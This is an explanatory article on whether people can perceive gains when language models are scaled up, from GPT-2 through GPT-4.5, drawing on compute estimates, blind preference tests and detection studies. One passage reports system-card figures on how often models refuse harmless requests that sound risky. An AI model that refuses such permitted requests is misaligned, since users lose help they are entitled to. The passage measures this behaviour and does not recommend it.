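# Can people see the difference when a language model is scaled up?

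## What is a scale-up, and what would count as a visible gain?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It takes the words so far, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. Developers have improved the models in several ways, the best known of which is to make them bigger and train them on more text, with more chips running for longer. A scale-up means training a new model with several times more computing power than its predecessor, usually ten times or more.

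Scale-ups have kept working by the measure engineers use. But whether users can see the improvement became an open dispute in February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5. According to the best-known account, the company had used about ten times as much computing power for it as for GPT-4, yet many testers could hardly tell its answers from those of the model they already had.

Most of the computing power in a scale-up goes into pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token throughout an enormous body of text. At each position, the model gives probabilities for the next token, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. Loss is the average penalty for these predictions, and the penalty is larger when the model gave the correct token a lower probability. A perfect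 predictor would have a loss of zero.

Loss falls smoothly as computing power grows, following a simple formula. The gains were so consistent that people began to call the pattern "scaling laws", as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts. Outsiders rarely see the numbers for commercial models, but in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own measurements of log-perplexity, which is the same quantity as loss. OpenAI tested each model on the same snapshot of company code, which it had held out of training. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.80 for later models, with models beginning to solve long-unsolved mathematics problems at around 0.76.

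Those numbers are easier to interpret as probabilities. Assuming natural logarithms, which are customary, 0.99 means that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, typically gave the right next token a probability of about 37 per cent. GPT-4's 0.91 corresponds to about 40 per cent, roughly three percentage points higher, and 0.76 corresponds to about 47 per cent.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took OpenAI's figures as confirmation of his title. The figures support that claim better than the scaling law, because OpenAI plotted loss against dates, and better data or algorithms can lower loss over time as well as greater scale can.

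Pretraining produces a model that can continue almost any text but doesn't behave much like an assistant. Post-training is all the training after that. People compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer, or the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards success (reinforcement learning). Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, reports in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that developers previously used about a hundred times more computing power for pretraining than for post-training. That began to change around September 2024 with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The new post-training methods improved models so much that a developer could cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance. Epoch AI gives the example of cutting pretraining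 from $200 million to $20 million while keeping post-training at $2 million, but warns that the ratio is rough and varies with the test.

This makes it harder to tell what a scale-up looks like to users. Since late 2024, models have been able to get much better without one, and GPT-5 probably used less computing power than GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 is a clearer case, since it isn't a reasoning model and OpenAI presented it as an example of scaling up compute and data in unsupervised learning, the company's term for what pretraining does. But its gains may not all come from scale, because OpenAI also changed the architecture and optimisation methods and developed new post-training techniques that used data from smaller models.

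### How much computing power went into each model

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. The figure usually covers only the final training run, not the experiments that led up to it. Developers of closed models seldom publish it, so most figures are outside estimates, which vary widely in quality.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on the hardware OpenAI used and how long the training lasted. It labels this estimate "low-precision". When a developer discloses too little for this calculation, Epoch estimates the compute from the model's scores on standard tests, using the amount of compute that usually goes with such scores. When Epoch tried this second method on models whose true compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent range from 1.1 to 5.

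For GPT-4.5, the choice of method matters a lot. In *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, Willison (2025) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had access to the model for a few days, as writing that it "saw 10X more pretraining compute than GPT4". Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, describing the project as "aiming for another 10x jump". Ten times GPT-4's compute would be about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but Epoch AI estimates 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only three times GPT-4's.

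Epoch appears to have inferred that lower number from test scores. If so, it doesn't help much here, because the method would mistake a huge model with disappointing scores for a medium-sized one. A true tenfold increase is also within the method's range of error. In a later article, Epoch expected GPT-4.5's training cost to be similar to that of Grok 4, a far larger model than 6.4 × 10²⁵ would imply. The tenfold figure seems more likely to be right, though it rests on remarks by two people, one of which describes an aim.

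Epoch AI notes that OpenAI has historically raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole number in the GPT series. Dividing GPT-4's figure by a hundred gives an estimate of about 2 × 10²³ floating-point operations for GPT-3. By the standard of those earlier releases, GPT-4.5 was half a generation beyond GPT-4 even with ten times the compute, because it takes two tenfold increases to make a hundredfold one.

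The largest training runs with public estimates are from Elon Musk's company xAI. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, as the largest known run. Transformer mentions claims that xAI had completed a run of 10²⁷, but calls them dubious because other estimates are closer to 10²⁶.

Two partial compute figures for the leading closed models of 2026 have surfaced since October. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a New York Times count of nearly an octillion (10²⁷) calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which would be almost fifty times the figure for GPT-4. In December a LessWrong user, backslashN (2026), passed on in *backslashN's Shortform* a statement by Anthropic that most of its frontier models had used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training. Someone replied that the claim covers only most of the year's Claude models, so the biggest ones, Mythos and Fable,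 may have used more. Neither figure is an estimate for a single model by its developer or by Epoch AI, and no such estimate seems to exist; the ten newest entries on Epoch's *Our latest work* in early December include nothing on the subject.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Where the figure comes from | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | about 2 × 10²³ | GPT-4's figure divided by the hundredfold step that Epoch AI describes | Rough |
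| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI, from hardware and training time | Low-precision, by Epoch's label |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | about 2 × 10²⁶ | Karpathy's "10X", quoted by Willison, applied to the GPT-4 estimate | Insider remarks, no published count |
| GPT-4.5 (2025), rival figure | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI, apparently from test scores | Low-precision, by Epoch's label |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI | High-precision, by Epoch's label |
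| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI | Disputed in both directions |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | at most 10²⁶ | Anthropic, relayed by backslashN | An upper limit for a group, second-hand |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | nearly 10²⁷ | New York Times, relayed by Parekh | Second-hand |

### Three things "better" can mean

When someone calls a new model better, they may mean that it has a lower loss, scores higher on benchmarks, or gives answers that a reader can see are different. People often switch between these meanings, which caused a fair amount of the argument about GPT-4.5.

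Loss is the easiest of the three to measure but the hardest to interpret. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that it covers only pretraining and so misses at least half the picture. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's own chart, although they came out almost three years apart and post-training and the move to reasoning had transformed what the models could do in between. Models can evidently improve a lot with hardly any change in loss, and it is at least conceivable that loss could change a lot with hardly any improvement. Nobody has a way to convert loss values into abilities, either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk whom thezvi quotes, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which value.

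A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as the share of questions a model gets right. On launch day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that GPT-4.5 "won't crush benchmarks" and spoke of a "different kind of intelligence", as Fortune (2025) reported. His warning was fair in comparison with reasoning models, but GPT-4.5 scored well above GPT-4o, OpenAI's everyday model at the time. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reported 62.5 per cent correct for GPT-4.5 and 38.2 for GPT-4o. On a coding test run by the programmer Paul Gauthier, Willison reports 45 per cent for GPT-4.5 and 23.1 for GPT-4o, though Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60 without using its reasoning mode. Someone who only asks for help with emails will not see the 24-point gain on hard factual questions.

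A visible gain is an improvement that a judge can see in the outputs without being told which model wrote them. Hiding the model's identity matters because knowing it may bias the judge. For example, GPT-4.5 cost developers thirty times as much per input token as GPT-4o, and a tester who knows which answer came from the more expensive model may look for reasons to like or dislike that answer.

There are two ways to show a noticeable gain. One is to find a prompt on which almost any judge would see that the new model does markedly better. An easy prompt may not reveal the difference, because both models can handle it. The other is to measure a win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one model's output to the other's. If judges compare 100 pairs of outputs and prefer the new model's in 57, its win rate is 57 per cent. A rate of 50 per cent would mean that judges had no overall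 preference.

OpenAI's human testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o in 56.8, 63.2 and 57.0 per cent of comparisons, depending on the kind of request. In five public polls that Karpathy ran, GPT-4o won four. A 57 per cent preference could arise in two ways. The new model might win outright on 14 prompts in every hundred and tie on the other 86, where judges would split evenly and give it another 43 wins. Or it might be slightly better on every prompt and much better on none. Only in the first case could people find clear examples of the improvement to post online.

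### The puzzle of early 2025

One commenter in the online discussion after GPT-4.5's launch argued, roughly, that when GPT-3 and GPT-4 came out, people easily found examples of behaviour that clearly set the new model apart, and immediately shared them widely. The GPT-4 examples were often obscure or tricky, so a casual user could easily miss them, but people who looked for them found plenty. With GPT-4.5, people posted pairs of answers and argued about which showed better taste, while to an outsider the answers in each pair looked mostly alike. The commenter asked where the examples were that people could appreciate without taste, if this scale-up resembled the earlier ones.

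Karpathy remembers the earlier releases differently. In notes that Willison quotes, he recalled a hackathon to find prompts on which GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5. Clear "slam dunk" examples existed but "were difficult to find", and with GPT-4.5, two years later, he felt he was back in the same hackathon. By his account, GPT-4.5 was a normal scale-up and the commenter exaggerates the contrast.

If the contrast is real, there are three possible explanations. Clear cases may have existed all along, but too few people had found and shared them, in which case the apparent plateau would pass as more people did. The gain may also have been small, because the models people actually compared GPT-4.5 with already had much of its improvement over the original GPT-4. Or noticeable behaviour may not improve in step with compute, so that a tenfold increase now makes about as much visible difference as a doubling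 once did, and obvious wins would return only with a much larger increase.

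## What did people notice at each step from GPT-2 to GPT-4.5?

Karpathy and the commenter disagree about how easy it was to see the earlier improvements, and both rely largely on memory. But there are also test results from those years. In most of these tests, the judges didn't know which model had written the text, or even whether a model had written it.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 a year later. Going by Epoch AI's hundredfold rule, the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was a much bigger scale-up than the one from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Both models continued text that a user had begun, rather than chatting, so the obvious test was whether readers could tell their output from human writing.

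In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues at OpenAI, who built GPT-3, asked readers to judge whether a person or GPT-3 had written each of a set of short news articles. Readers were right about 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. The team also included a deliberately poor model as a check, and readers were right about 86 per cent of the time with that one, so they could do the task when the writing was bad enough.

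Brown and colleagues didn't run their test on GPT-2, so their result doesn't show what changed between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Clark, August and colleagues (2021) gave both models the same test in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*. They collected 50 stories, 50 local news articles and 50 recipes written by people, then had each model write 50 of each. The human-written stories came from a Reddit forum and began "Once upon a time". Both models received the same three human-written samples to imitate, followed by the same openings, such as a headline and first sentence or a dish's name and ingredients. The researchers used only texts of at least 100 words and cut each one off shortly after the 100th word.

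The readers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each read five passages, some by people and some by a single model, and rated them on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". They also had to explain their ratings or suggest how to make the text seem more human. Each combination of model and type of text had 130 readers, for a total of 780 readers and 3,900 ratings.

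Readers were right 57.9 per cent of the time in the GPT-2 groups and 49.9 per cent in the GPT-3 groups, which is about the same as chance. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62 to 48 per cent. It fell from 57 to 51 per cent for news and from 55 to 50 per cent for recipes.

Eight points is a modest difference for a scale-up of about a hundredfold. Even GPT-2's texts fooled these readers most of the time. If they recognised some texts and guessed at the rest, a score of 57.9 means they recognised about 16 in every hundred. The set-up may have made GPT-2 look better than it was. As Clark and colleagues acknowledge, people didn't usually give it three samples to imitate, and a passage of about a hundred words gives a weak model little chance to become incoherent.

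The readers also disagreed with one another. Clark and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree completely and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. For GPT-2 it was 0.10 on stories, 0.09 on news and 0.03 on recipes, and for GPT-3 it was 0.03, 0.05 and 0.00. With agreement near zero, the readers were mostly guessing. If almost all of them had taken some GPT-3 texts for human and recognised the others as machine-written, average accuracy could still have been close to the observed 49.9 per cent, but agreement would have been high.

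The readers didn't seem to know that they were guessing. About half of their ratings were "definitely" human or "definitely" machine, and that share hardly differed between the two models. In 150 of the explanations from the GPT-3 groups, the researchers found nearly twice as many comments about form as about content, and spelling, grammar and punctuation came up most. "Usually AI has terrible grammer and messes up," one reader wrote. GPT-3 seldom made such mistakes, so these readers were looking for the faults of older models. They also gave the same reasons for opposite verdicts. For example, some took a grammatical error as a sign of a machine, and others took it as a sign of a person.

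Clark and colleagues then tried to train new readers. One group got written advice on what to look for, another got three practice texts with the answers explained, and a third got the same practice texts paired with texts from the opposite source. Only the second method improved accuracy significantly overall, to about 55 per cent. The gain was largest on stories but wasn't significant for any one kind of text. Readers given three practice texts thus recovered roughly five of the eight points lost when the model was scaled up a hundredfold, which suggests that the result depends heavily on who is judging and what they have seen before.

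People who used the models remember a much bigger change than readers noticed in sample passages. TBPN Digest's *GPT-4.5 reviewed* (2025), a short summary of the debate, describes GPT-2 as a "confused toy" and GPT-3 as the start of real capability. The commenter also recalls that distinctive examples from GPT-3 spread quickly. These memories can be accurate even though Clark's readers scored at chance. Users could ask for things that GPT-2 couldn't do at all, while the readers saw only short pieces of ordinary prose, which GPT-2 could already write passably.

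The detection test was also nearly useless for later models. Once readers can only guess whether a person or a model wrote a short passage, a better model can't lower their accuracy any further. Someone who repeated the study with GPT-4 might well have got 50 per cent again and concluded that nothing had improved.

### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

The next model to reach a wide public was GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in ChatGPT in November 2022. It's hard to count as a plain scale-up because ChatGPT also depended on post-training that taught the model to hold a conversation. GPT-4 followed in March 2023. The blog post *GPT4.5* relays Karpathy's rule of thumb that each half-step in the version number takes about ten times more compute. By that rule, the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 multiplied compute by about as much as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, so it's the closest precedent.

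When OpenAI announced GPT-4, it warned that the difference from GPT-3.5 could be subtle in casual conversation, but said it showed once a task was complex enough. One of its examples was a simulated bar exam, on which GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%.

The best figure for what judges saw comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Human labellers compared GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's answers to 5,214 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT or to OpenAI's interface for developers. They chose the answer closer to what the user would have wanted, without knowing which model had written it, and preferred GPT-4's on 70.2 per cent of the prompts. OpenAI had first removed very short and very common prompts, which probably raised GPT-4's share, because both models can give a good answer to a greeting.

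At this step, Karpathy and others at a hackathon had trouble finding prompts where GPT-4 did better. He doesn't say how many prompts they tried or how many wins they found. TBPN Digest lists the small improvements GPT-4 was supposed to bring: more creative word choice, a better grasp of nuance in the prompt and fewer made-up facts.

The commenter wrote down some observations shortly after GPT-4 came out, which makes them better evidence than a recollection two years later. They included puzzle-like questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong and GPT-4 got right. GPT-4 seemed more attentive and harder to trick. It also got many more obscure facts right and confidently made things up on fewer subjects, because it either answered correctly or replied that it didn't know.

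Karpathy and the commenter both said that someone chatting with GPT-4 about everyday matters could miss the improvement, as OpenAI had also warned, but they differed on how long a person had to search to find it. This may be partly because they were searching for different things, since a difference is easier to recognise when one model fails a trick question than when one writes a better essay. They may also have differed because the commenter was drawing on posts from a whole community and Karpathy on a single event.

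If GPT-4 never did worse and labellers split evenly whenever the two answers were equally good, a preference rate of 70.2 per cent means that GPT-4 was plainly better on about 40 prompts in every hundred. With that many, nobody would have needed a hackathon to find examples. If Karpathy remembers correctly, then, labellers must often have preferred GPT-4's answer by a small margin, so a preference rate of 70 per cent is possible even when few examples show a clear difference.

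### From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5

OpenAI ran a similar comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o in February 2025. Lockwood matches the three published win rates for GPT-4.5 to types of request: 56.8 per cent for creative, 63.2 per cent for professional and 57.0 per cent for everyday. Surprisingly, testers' preference for GPT-4.5 was weakest on creative requests, although OpenAI's launch post recommended it for writing and design and praised its "stronger aesthetic intuition and creativity".

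Some people thought the critics were underrating these numbers. thezvi's *On GPT-4.5* quotes the podcaster Nathan Labenz, who argued that 63 per cent on professional queries was a good result because GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 "only 70/30". That's fair for professional queries, where GPT-4.5's margin above 50 per cent was about two-thirds the size of GPT-4's, but for creative and everyday requests it was only about one-third. The professional figure is probably the better one to compare with GPT-4's, since OpenAI had filtered the easy prompts out of the earlier test.

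OpenAI also published examples of the replies its testers were choosing between. In one, a user writes that they are having a hard time after failing a test. GPT-4o replies with a numbered list of six suggestions, from seeking support to making a study plan. GPT-4.5 answers in four short sentences and asks whether the user wants to talk about what happened or would like a distraction. The difference is easy to see, but whether the second reply is better depends on what the user wanted, and GPT-4o would probably give a similar one if asked for short, conversational answers. This example is therefore much weaker evidence of a more capable model than a puzzle that only one of the two can solve.

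#### Karpathy's polls

The result that most shaped opinion came from a thread Karpathy posted on X at the end of February. Kowatek's *Industry observers say GPT-4.5 is an “odd” model, question its price* reproduces his description of the design. He picked five "funny/amusing" prompts, posted each with one response from the older model and one from GPT-4.5, and let people vote for the better response without knowing which model wrote it. He promised to reveal the answers after eight hours.

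GPT-4.5 won only the first of the five polls. Blockchain News' *Comparative Analysis of User Preferences Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5* (2025), an article mainly about cryptocurrency prices, relays GPT-4.5's share of the vote in the first three: 56, 43 and 35 per cent. GPT-4 also won the fourth and fifth.

Karpathy chose the kind of task on which he expected GPT-4.5 to do well, so any bias in the selection should have favoured it. Still, five prompts are too few to overturn OpenAI's figures. A model with a 57 per cent chance of winning each poll would win at most one of five polls about one time in nine.

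Accounts differ on which older model Karpathy used in his polls. Willison and the blogger who reviewed GPT-4.5 both say it was GPT-4o. Karpathy wrote that one response was "from 4", and he called it the "GPT4 vs. GPT4.5 poll" when he announced the results. In his notes on the release, he also used "GPT4" for the model that had competed with GPT-3.5 in the hackathon, which can only be the original GPT-4. GPT-4 is therefore the better-supported answer, though he may have been shortening "GPT-4o". If he used GPT-4, the polls covered the whole tenfold step, and it is harder to explain the votes by saying the older model had already caught up.

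According to TBPN Digest, Karpathy thought GPT-4.5's response was better in all five cases and attributed his disagreement with the voters to taste, since he could see a sharper joke or a more sophisticated rhyme scheme where casual readers couldn't. thezvi quotes Nabeel Qureshi, who agreed with Karpathy and found the difference between the two poems "so stark and obvious" that the vote shocked him.

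Karpathy, however, had produced the responses and knew which model wrote each one, while his voters didn't. thezvi, who has reviewed many models and wasn't trying to guess which model wrote which response, sided with the majority on all but one question and so preferred the older model on three of the five. He said that in those three cases he thought both responses were bad and picked the one that seemed slightly less awful. When he asked Claude to guess the writer and pick the better response, its answers looked random.

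GPT-4.5's responses may have been better in ways that only a few readers could tell, but showing this would require readers with good taste who agree with one another without knowing which response is which. Clark's readers in 2021 were also confident, but they didn't agree with one another. In a later post that thezvi quotes, Karpathy worried that this kind of informal testing was misleading because the samples were too small and it was too easy to confirm what one already believed. He concluded that he didn't really know how good the current models were.

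GPT-4.5 did better with a larger group of voters on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type their own prompts and choose between answers from two unnamed models. It took first place in several categories, including creative writing, coding and multi-turn conversation, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 dominates multiple categories on Chatbot Arena*. Grok 3, which entered the rankings at the same time, tied for first overall. The Arena result deserves more weight than five polls because it covers far more prompts and nobody picked them to make a point. But a ranking gives only the order of the models, so GPT-4.5 could have led GPT-4o by a margin too small for any single visitor to notice. Karpathy also thought that developers had by then begun to tailor their models to the site.

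#### What testers and reviewers reported

Reviewers who knew which model they were using mostly noticed a change in manner. In Every's *GPT-4.5 Won't Blow Your Mind. It Might Befriend It Instead*, testers called GPT-4.5 "not a major step up from 4o" and listed fewer refusals, better formatting, less rigidity and answers that were more human. In a typical comparison, from TechRadar's *ChatGPT 4.5 understands subtext, but it doesn't feel like an enormous leap*, the reviewer asked both models who had won the Oscar for best actress in 2023 and what made the performance stand out. Both correctly named Michelle Yeoh, but GPT-4o gave its reasons in an essay with a numbered list, while GPT-4.5 replied more as a person would.

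Such impressions can easily be wrong. The TechRadar reviewer also found GPT-4.5's picture for a poem much more realistic than GPT-4o's, although both models used the same image generator, DALL-E 3. The models may have given it different instructions, or the difference may have been ordinary variation between pictures.

Every's "fewer refusals" doesn't match OpenAI's measurements either. In the *GPT-4.5 System Card*, the safety report released with the model, OpenAI (2025) counted how often each model answered harmless requests that sounded risky. On one set, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o both answered 71 per cent. On another, GPT-4.5 answered 85 per cent and GPT-4o 89 per cent. On requests that combined text with an image, GPT-4.5 answered 31 per cent and GPT-4o 48 per cent. GPT-4.5 therefore refused at least as often as GPT-4o in these tests. Every's testers may have asked about other things, or a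 refusal in a warmer tone may have felt less like a refusal.

Some people were very enthusiastic about GPT-4.5. thezvi's collection includes a tester who called it the first model that "can actually write", and the economist Tyler Cowen, who said it had made him laugh more that week than any human being had. Cowen thought that OpenAI had tried to improve only the model's aesthetics. thezvi doubts this, because the company surely hoped for gains everywhere. He also read a set of examples in which GPT-4.5's writing was clearly better than GPT-4's, and agreed that it was better but didn't think it was good. Such examples may have failed to impress outsiders partly because two mediocre poems look alike to someone who doesn't care for either.

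A few people reported gains on something more definite than style. Scott Wu, the head of the coding-agent company Cognition, wrote that GPT-4.5 showed "massive improvements" over GPT-4o on its internal tests, especially on software architecture questions and tasks that spanned several systems. On OpenAI's own test of facts about people, GPT-4.5's accuracy was 78 per cent and GPT-4o's was 28 per cent, so the difference must have been clear to anyone who asked about the right people. The blog post *GPT4.5* instead compared the model's answers to five broad questions, such as how to console someone who has lost a job after 20 years, with those of four rival models. It considered speed and price as well as quality, and chose Google's much cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash.

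#### A second test of passing for human

In the spring of 2025, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, asked the same question as Brown and Clark, but used live conversations instead of short passages. Dataconomy's *GPT-4.5 out-humans humans in new test* (2025) reports that nearly 300 participants each chatted with a person and a model, then decided which was which. They mistook GPT-4o for the human 21 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for GPT-4.5. The figure for GPT-4.5 rose to 73 per cent when the researchers instructed it to play a character who knew a lot about pop culture.

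This is the strongest evidence from any blind test that people could detect a difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. But the difference is in how human the models seem, which is only loosely related to how capable they are. The persona instructions also had a larger effect (37 points) than the change from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 (15 points).

Participants correctly picked out GPT-4o 79 per cent of the time, while readers in 2021 couldn't pick out GPT-3 at all, even though GPT-4o is by far the more capable model. The participants judging GPT-4o were in a chat, so they could ask follow-up questions and compare the model with a real person. Developers also train chatbots to behave like helpful assistants, which makes them easy to recognise.

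### The steps side by side

The table shows the results for each step. The compute ratios in the first two rows come from rules of thumb. In the GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI says the model improves on GPT-4's "computational efficiency by more than 10x". Efficiency normally means getting more out of the same compute, so this doesn't confirm that OpenAI used ten times as much.

| Step | Compute ratio | Judges | Measure | Result |
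|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | about 100 | 780 online workers, in Clark and colleagues | Share of texts correctly identified as human or machine | 57.9% with GPT-2, 49.9% with GPT-3 |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | about 10 | OpenAI's labellers, on 5,214 prompts | Share of prompts on which they preferred the newer model | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | unknown for GPT-4o | Human testers at OpenAI | Share of requests on which they preferred the newer model | 56.8% creative, 63.2% professional, 57.0% everyday |
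| GPT-4 (or GPT-4o) to GPT-4.5 | about 10 from GPT-4 | Karpathy's readers on X | Majority vote on five prompts | Newer model won one of five |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | unknown for GPT-4o | Nearly 300 participants, in Dataconomy | Share of chats in which they took the model for the human | 21% for GPT-4o, 36% for GPT-4.5 without a persona |

The first and last rows measure whether a model seems human, and the others measure which answer people prefer, so the results column doesn't show a single trend. A model can improve on one measure without improving on the other. The scales also differ, since 50 per cent in Clark's test meant that the model had done as well as it could, while in a preference test it means that the model hasn't improved.

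The older models in these comparisons aren't equivalent either. GPT-3.5 came out before GPT-4, but GPT-4o came out more than a year after GPT-4, so OpenAI's testers didn't see the full difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 when they compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o. Every step also brought new post-training, and none of these tests can separate its effect from that of scale.

OpenAI's two preference tests are the most alike, but even they used different prompts. For GPT-4, OpenAI used real requests and discarded the trivial ones. For GPT-4.5, it sorted requests into three types, and its launch post didn't give the number of prompts or describe the testers. GPT-4.5's scores on professional and creative requests differ by about six points, nearly as much as its professional score differs from GPT-4's 70.2. A different mix of prompts could therefore have made GPT-4.5 look like either a fairly normal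 successor to GPT-4 or a disappointment.

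## How do evaluators find what a new model does differently?

How testers choose their prompts matters if a different mix could have changed the verdict on GPT-4.5. Elicitation is choosing prompts, tools and instructions to bring out what a model can do. Most people do it by typing whatever comes to mind. More systematic methods exist, and each is better at finding some kinds of difference than others.

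### Hunting by hand

The simplest method is to guess where the old model is weak and ask both models questions that test those weaknesses. Trick puzzles, like those the commenter tried on GPT-4, are popular because anyone can check the answer.

A single try at a puzzle can mislead, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random and may solve a puzzle once but fail it the next time. Suppose the old model solves a certain kind of puzzle 40 per cent of the time and the new one 60 per cent. If a tester asks each model once, the new model will be right and the old one wrong 36 per cent of the time, which makes the difference look larger than it is. The reverse will happen 16 per cent of the time. Testers need repeated tries to estimate how often each model succeeds.

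The commenter also looked for questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. GPT-4 got famous facts right and often admitted that it didn't know the most obscure ones. In between were facts it was confidently wrong about, a range the commenter called a "wedge". Questions from the old model's wedge are good for spotting improvement, because a new model may know the answers that the old one makes up. Both models would get more famous facts right and decline to answer questions about much more obscure ones.

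As models improve, they make up fewer answers, because they know more facts and are better at recognising what they don't know. Suppose 1,000 facts are ordered from easiest to hardest. One model is right about the first 500, makes up answers about the next 300 and declines the rest. Its successor is right about the first 600, makes up answers about the next 100 and declines the rest. The first model left 300 confident errors for a better model to correct, but the second leaves only 100. A third model could still stand out by answering questions that the second declined, but it has fewer chances to correct a plain error.

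The commenter doubted that the wedge had become too small to find by the time of GPT-4.5, because GPT-4.5 still made confident mistakes about moderately obscure things. For example, it described Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American, as an Israeli blogger. OpenAI's SimpleQA scores also suggest that the wedge could still be found. GPT-4.5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4o, so on at least 24 of every hundred questions, GPT-4.5 was right and GPT-4o wasn't. Someone with a list of such questions would have found wins for GPT-4.5 within minutes, but they would have needed the answers too, since a confident error looks just like a correct answer.

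How often a model declines also depends on the prompt. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, gave GPT-3 a prompt that allowed it to answer "I don't know", and it gave that answer even to many fairly easy questions. When he asked some of the same questions with another tester's prompt, which didn't suggest that answer, GPT-3 answered them wrongly instead.

Testers can also misjudge how obscure a topic is. One tester asked GPT-3 about an Estonian politician with 33,000 Google hits, and it described him as a software developer. The tester suspected that GPT-3's training data contained an unusual amount about people in AI. If so, testers who asked about their own colleagues would have overestimated its knowledge.

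### Fixed prompts and test batteries

Some testers keep a personal set of prompts and give it to each new model, because inventing new questions for every release makes releases hard to compare. This takes little effort, and the tester remembers how earlier models answered. But a personal set is usually small and reflects one person's interests, and if the tester posts the prompts online, later models may be trained on them.

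A prompt's wording can also favour one model over another. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) compared paraphrases of the same request and found that different models often did worst on different wordings, though models from the same family agreed more. A tester who uses a prompt they refined for the old model may therefore underrate the new one.

In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) first gave six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic parts of a standard human IQ test, which is a test battery (a benchmark made up of several subtests). On a scale where the average person scores 10, all six models scored 19 for repeating strings of digits and 1 for spotting what was missing from a picture, so neither subtest showed any difference between the models.

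The researchers, most of them at Google, then wrote a harder battery of 428 multiple-choice questions in nine subtests. For example, the digit strings now had up to 1,600 items. They gave the battery to six of Google's Gemini models, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models on six of the subtests.

| Subtest | Questions | 1.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 2.5 Pro | 3.1 Pro |
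|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions of mostly rare words | 184 | 95.7 | 96.7 | 97.8 | 99.5 |
| Balance-scale algebra, in words | 39 | 46.2 | 61.5 | 89.7 | 97.4 |
| Balance-scale algebra, in pictures | 39 | 30.8 | 28.2 | 69.2 | 97.4 |
| Reversing a string of digits | 18 | 38.9 | 55.6 | 88.9 | 100 |
| Completing a visual pattern | 45 | 28.9 | 35.6 | 62.2 | 80.0 |
| Spotting what is missing from a picture | 49 | 53.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 79.6 |

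An evaluator who asked these models only about the meanings of words would have seen almost no progress and missed their obvious improvement on questions about balance scales.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also found that, overall, 3.1 Pro's odds of answering correctly were 52 times those of 1.5 Flash, after adjusting for the difficulty of each question. Odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so if 1.5 Flash had an even chance on a question, 3.1 Pro would get it right about 98 per cent of the time. Over the whole battery, the share of correct answers rose from about 66 to 95 per cent.

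The same calculation suggests that little of this came from size alone. Flash models are the cheaper line and Pro models the more powerful one. Going from Flash to Pro within the 1.5 or 2.5 generation multiplied the odds by less than two, while going from 1.5 Pro to 2.5 Pro multiplied them by about six, and from 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro by about five. New generations bring new training methods as well as any increase in compute, and the study gives no compute figures, so the battery can show that a model is better but not why.

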